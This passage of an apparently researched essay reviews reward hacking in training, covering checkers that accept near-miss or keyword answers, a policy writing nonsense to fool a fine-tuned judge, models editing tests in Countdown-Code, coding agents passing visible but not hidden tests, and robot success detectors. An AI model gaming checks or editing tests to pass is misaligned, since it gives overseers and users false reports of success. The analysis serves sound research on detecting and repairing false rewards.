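| Only the false successes | 28% | 88% | 99% |

When the detector's errors are random, the agent can repeat only the real successes, because the accepted failures are ordinary failures and the detector rejects 98% of them next time. If the detector always accepts a particular failing behaviour, and the agent can also repeat its real successes, the detector accepts everything after one round, and the mixture of real successes and accepted failures stops changing.

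The share of attempts that use the trick rises when the trick always fools the detector but real attempts still succeed only about 5% of the time, because past successes were mostly luck. Over two rounds, the true success rate falls from 5% to 3.7% and then 0.6%. Someone who saw only the detector's reports would think training was going very well, because the acceptance rate climbs from 7% to 31% and then 89%.

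Random errors do have a cost. Let t be the share of successes that the detector accepts and f the share of failures. If the errors depend only on whether the attempt succeeded, then

p(accepted | s, a) = f + (t − f) × p(success | s, a)

As in the earlier calibration example, the factor t − f alone doesn't change the preference between actions, but the added constant f weakens the preference for the better one. Suppose two actions are equally likely before conditioning and succeed 5% and 1% of the time. With the 2% error rate above, their acceptance rates are 6.9% and 3.0%, so the better action's share after conditioning is 70% instead of 83%. The better action still ranks first as long as t is larger than f.

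*Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts the same threshold for training on checked answers. If t is above f, random errors slow learning but don't reverse it, although a penalty for leaving the original policy can also lower the model's final level. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a model's score on a mathematics test rose from 4.8% to 72.0% when the checker reversed its verdicts on 40% of the training questions, and to 75.9% when the verdicts were correct. Another model collapsed when the checker reversed only 30% of the verdicts.

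A rising score is weak evidence that the success signal was reliable. Training one mathematics model with random rewards raised its score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse with random rewards, and researchers still disagree about why the first model improved.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added errors to an exact checker for arithmetic problems. One version also accepted answers close to the right one. Within about 50 training steps, it was accepting almost every wrong answer the model gave, and learning stalled.

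Other faulty checkers accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Accuracy reached 85.6% with the exact checker, 64.3% when the word was one that often opens a worked solution, and 0.6% when it was one associated with computer code. The models adopted the whole style of answer the word belonged to, which for code meant inventing a program's output. The damage therefore depended on how often the model already used that style and how often such answers were correct.

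A checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how much it harmed training. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that their checker accepted, so that it covered errors in only one direction. The checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but training produced a worse final result. Systematic false rejections did less harm. A checker that rejected every correct answer written in English delayed learning until the model found a way around the rule (one model switched to Chinese), and accuracy then improved.

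Checkers in actual use differ greatly in the kinds of error they make. Gupta and Joshi collected the error rates below. The first two rows come from the same test of competition mathematics, and the third comes from a test that used artificially corrupted wrong answers. The last two columns show what these rates imply for models that are right 5% or 50% of the time.

| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | False share at 5% | False share at 50% |
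|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0% | 10.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 88% | 29% |
| Learned reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 38% | 3% |

A language model is therefore least suitable as a checker when the problems are hard for the model in training. Rule-based checkers have the opposite weakness of rejecting correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that when common rule-based checkers accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time, but they recognised only 86% of correct answers on average and 78% on the hardest set. They missed more correct answers when they checked stronger models.

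To recover those missed answers, Huang and colleagues had a small language model recheck the rejected ones. This raised the trained policy's average test score from 55.0 to 57.3. They then fine-tuned the small model to judge better. On a fixed set of answers, the share of its acceptances that were correct rose from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers it accepted rose from 49% to 62%.

The fine-tuned checker was worse as a reward. After about 450 training iterations, the scores it gave rose sharply, while an independent judge, GPT-4o, found fewer and fewer correct answers. The policy had learned to write meaningless text that the checker accepted. The best score in that run was 55.6, hardly better than with rules alone.

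The original small model had no such trouble in training, but a separate test showed that nonsense could often fool it too. The policy may not have found the weakness, so a training run without visible exploitation doesn't show that a checker is robust. A checker that gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning was more robust in both training and the separate test. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of the independent judge's throughout training.

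### Programs that pass their tests

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task where a model has to solve an arithmetic puzzle by completing a program, but can also edit the problem or the test. A stronger model supplied 15,599 solutions that passed the test, but it had cheated in about 1.2% of them.

Several models imitated these solutions and then trained with the test result as their reward. At one stage, 80% to 90% of the attempts by two of these models were false successes. Without the imitation step, only two of eight models learned to cheat, and one model never learned to cheat even with that step. A share of false successes far below 28% can therefore be enough to start the process, at least in some models.

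*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found almost no growth in the share of wrongly accepted programs during a controlled experiment. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short programming tasks. In one set of runs the reward came from the usual tests, about three per task, and in the other from about 105 automatically generated ones. With the usual tests, 14.5% of accepted programs failed the larger set in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. On new problems, the two sets of runs ended 0.2 percentage points apart, and the data rule out a disadvantage for the weaker tests of more than about 0.75 points.

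The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake, and training did not make them more common. This resembles the case where an agent can repeat both its real and its false successes. The two studies probably differ because editing a test works on every task, while the mistakes in Zhang's experiment were counted as successes only on particular tasks, so the model had no general trick to learn. Zhang's experiment also lasted only 400 steps and used small models, so it does not show what larger models would do in longer training.

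Coding agents can also optimise against tests without any change to their weights, by revising a program until it passes. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature separately, but hidden tests used the features together, as the specification required. Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests, depending on how it searched for solutions. In the worst tenth of all runs, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 points with every tenfold increase in program size, and more rounds of revision did not reliably close it.

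Zhao and colleagues use the gap as their measure of reward hacking, which seems too broad. An agent that builds each feature honestly but fails to connect them gets the same low score as one that memorises the test inputs, and they found examples of both. In both cases, though, the visible tests were misleading for the user.

Other benchmarks test for gaming more directly. *EvilGenie* (2025) found it in all three commercial coding agents studied. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate fell as capability rose, but gaming may have moved to tasks harder than those in the benchmark. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, 57.1% of judgements classed the agent's final submission as reward hacking. Because the shortcuts were planted, this figure doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary work.

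A program can pass sound tests and still not be what people want. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that maintainers of open-source projects would refuse to merge about half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard benchmark's tests. According to The Decoder, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes. The agents were from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would. Maintainers judge whether a change is worth having in the project as well as whether it runs correctly, so more tests of the same kind would not prevent some of these refusals.

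### Robots that train on a detector's word

There is much evidence on how well robot success detectors judge finished attempts, but little on what happens when a policy is trained with their judgements as its reward. Chen, for example, leaves using RoboJev as a training reward to future work.

*VLAW* (2026) trains robot policies with a vision-language model as the judge. The judge answered "yes" too often when asked for a plain yes or no, so the method counts an attempt as a success only if the judge gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced the number of false successes. If a similar threshold in the earlier example accepted only 60% of successes and 0.5% of failures, the share of accepted attempts that were actually failures would fall from 28% to 14%, but 20 real successes in every 1,000 attempts would be discarded. A threshold helps less once the policy has found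 failures for which the judge gives "yes" a high probability.

*TOPReward* (2026) reports a detector that scores a random success higher than a random failure 96.5% of the time, on 279 recorded attempts. Imitation learning weighted by the detector's scores raised a real robot arm's result from 1 to 3 out of 10 on one task and from 1.33 to 2.33 on another. Ten trials per task are too few to establish much, and imitating recorded attempts gives a policy little opportunity to exploit the detector's weaknesses.

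Combining detectors may not help much either. When Navasardyan and colleagues took a majority vote among their three best detectors, balanced accuracy rose only from 76% to 78%, and on assembly tasks the vote was right just 55% of the time.

### Finding and repairing false reports

None of this evidence suggests that naming a real event is enough to protect the signal. The policy responds to the report, so the event affects training only as far as the report tracks it. But a real event gives people something to check the report against, and several studies show how they can use such checks.

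Researchers can look for errors in the tests before training starts. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and ran those that passed the usual tests against the larger set. The tasks where many of these programs failed were largely the ones where false successes later appeared in training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the tasks this audit flagged, 45.9% of accepted programs were false successes, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the false successes.

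Audits need checking too. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 false successes using written rules and found that only 48% were definitely wrong programs. Many of the others had failed the additional tests because those tests were faulty or assumed a particular convention. OpenAI describes a similar fault in a widely used coding benchmark, whose tests can be too strict because developers wrote them to confirm one specific change. In another study in Gupta and Joshi's review, 61.9% of the repair tests written by a language model were defective. People can at least settle such disputes by running the program and reading the specification.

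Designers can also retrain a detector on the failures that fooled it, which is how VICE outperformed a fixed classifier. When one group did this with a language-model judge, the average number of false acceptances per training run fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judge prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original. But a new search found inputs that fooled the retrained judge between 9% and 31% of the time, so one round of retraining is unlikely to fix the problem for long.

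Egashira and colleagues found that replacing the faulty checker with the exact one at regular intervals helped, within limits. Using the exact checker on one step in ten was mostly enough to prevent training from stalling, but preventing collapse required it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept triggering the faulty checker's error while also learning to give correct answers.

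### Proof checkers as the limiting case

Reports of success come closest to being perfect in formal proof. In a language such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules. A model can't get an invalid proof past the kernel with confident wording or an unusual format, so false acceptance is very unlikely.

The kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to write that statement, and it may not express the intended problem. Suppose a theorem should cover every whole number above 5, but a mistake restricts it to numbers that are above 5 and below 3. No such numbers exist, so any claim about them is true, and a valid proof of the theorem does nothing to establish the intended result.

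*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) audits five collections of Lean problems. As Gupta and Joshi report, it lists 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. They include empty statements like the one above, which make models look better than they are, and unprovable statements, which make models look worse. Automatic tools can catch some of these defects, but only someone who understands what the problem was meant to state can spot the others. Engineers who verify software have long known about the same difficulty, because a proof that a program meets its specification doesn't show that the specification is correct.

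Translation errors also matter when proofs serve as rewards. One method takes the answer that a model gives most often, translates it into a formal statement and accepts the answer if the statement is proved. Of the answers it accepts, 84.5% are right. If proof checking is perfect, the other 15.5% must come mostly from translation errors. The method still trained models about as well as known correct answers did. For one model, the average score on nine tests was 35.40 with the method and 35.56 with known answers.

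### Learned reward models, and a comparison nobody has made

The usual alternative to a checkable event is a reward model, a neural network that learns from people's preferences between answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends checkable rewards wherever a task allows them, because a program gives the same score every time with very little computation and is harder for a policy to exploit than a reward model. The guide notes, however, that programs mostly can't check whether an open-ended answer is helpful. Consistent scoring also means that a weak set of tests accepts the same wrong program every time, so the error doesn't average out.

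Many success detectors are neural networks with the same kind of exploitable errors as reward models, whatever their output is called. But their scores can be easier to check. If a detector accepts a robot parked beside its dock, anyone can look and see that the robot hasn't docked, whereas the only way to check a reward model's preference for a flattering answer is to ask more people, who may disagree with one another or enjoy the flattery too.

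That doesn't always count against reward models. When the aim is a story that readers enjoy, readers' judgements are very close to the wanted outcome, much closer than any event a program can check, such as the story's length. Accuracy on a fixed test also doesn't settle which signal is better to train on. Gupta and Joshi describe a checklist-based judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test but trained better policies.

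None of these studies separates the benefit of a real event from the benefit of a detector that happened to be more accurate at the start. An experiment could do so with tasks whose true result the experimenters know and the agent doesn't, such as docking in a simulator. The experimenters would train two networks of the same design, one on whether each attempt succeeded and the other on people's preferences between attempts. They would then adjust the networks until both made the same number of false acceptances and the same number of false rejections on the untrained agent's attempts. Copies of the same agent would then train against each network. In half the runs, the experimenters would regularly collect new success labels or preferences for the highest-scoring attempts, spending the same effort on both, and retrain the network.

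Studies testing whether a success signal stays reliable when it is optimised would have to record true successes and users' satisfaction separately throughout, and use several families of models. In Gupta and Joshi's review, 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy used a model from the Qwen family.

If the success detector held up better even without new labels, learning from a real event would itself protect the signal. Huang and colleagues' results make that seem doubtful, since their fine-tuned checker learned from factual labels and still failed. If the two networks failed equally without retraining and only the success detector recovered with it, the protection would come from people checking the facts again. If both recovered equally well, people's preferences would have been as good a guide as the facts, at least for docking a robot.
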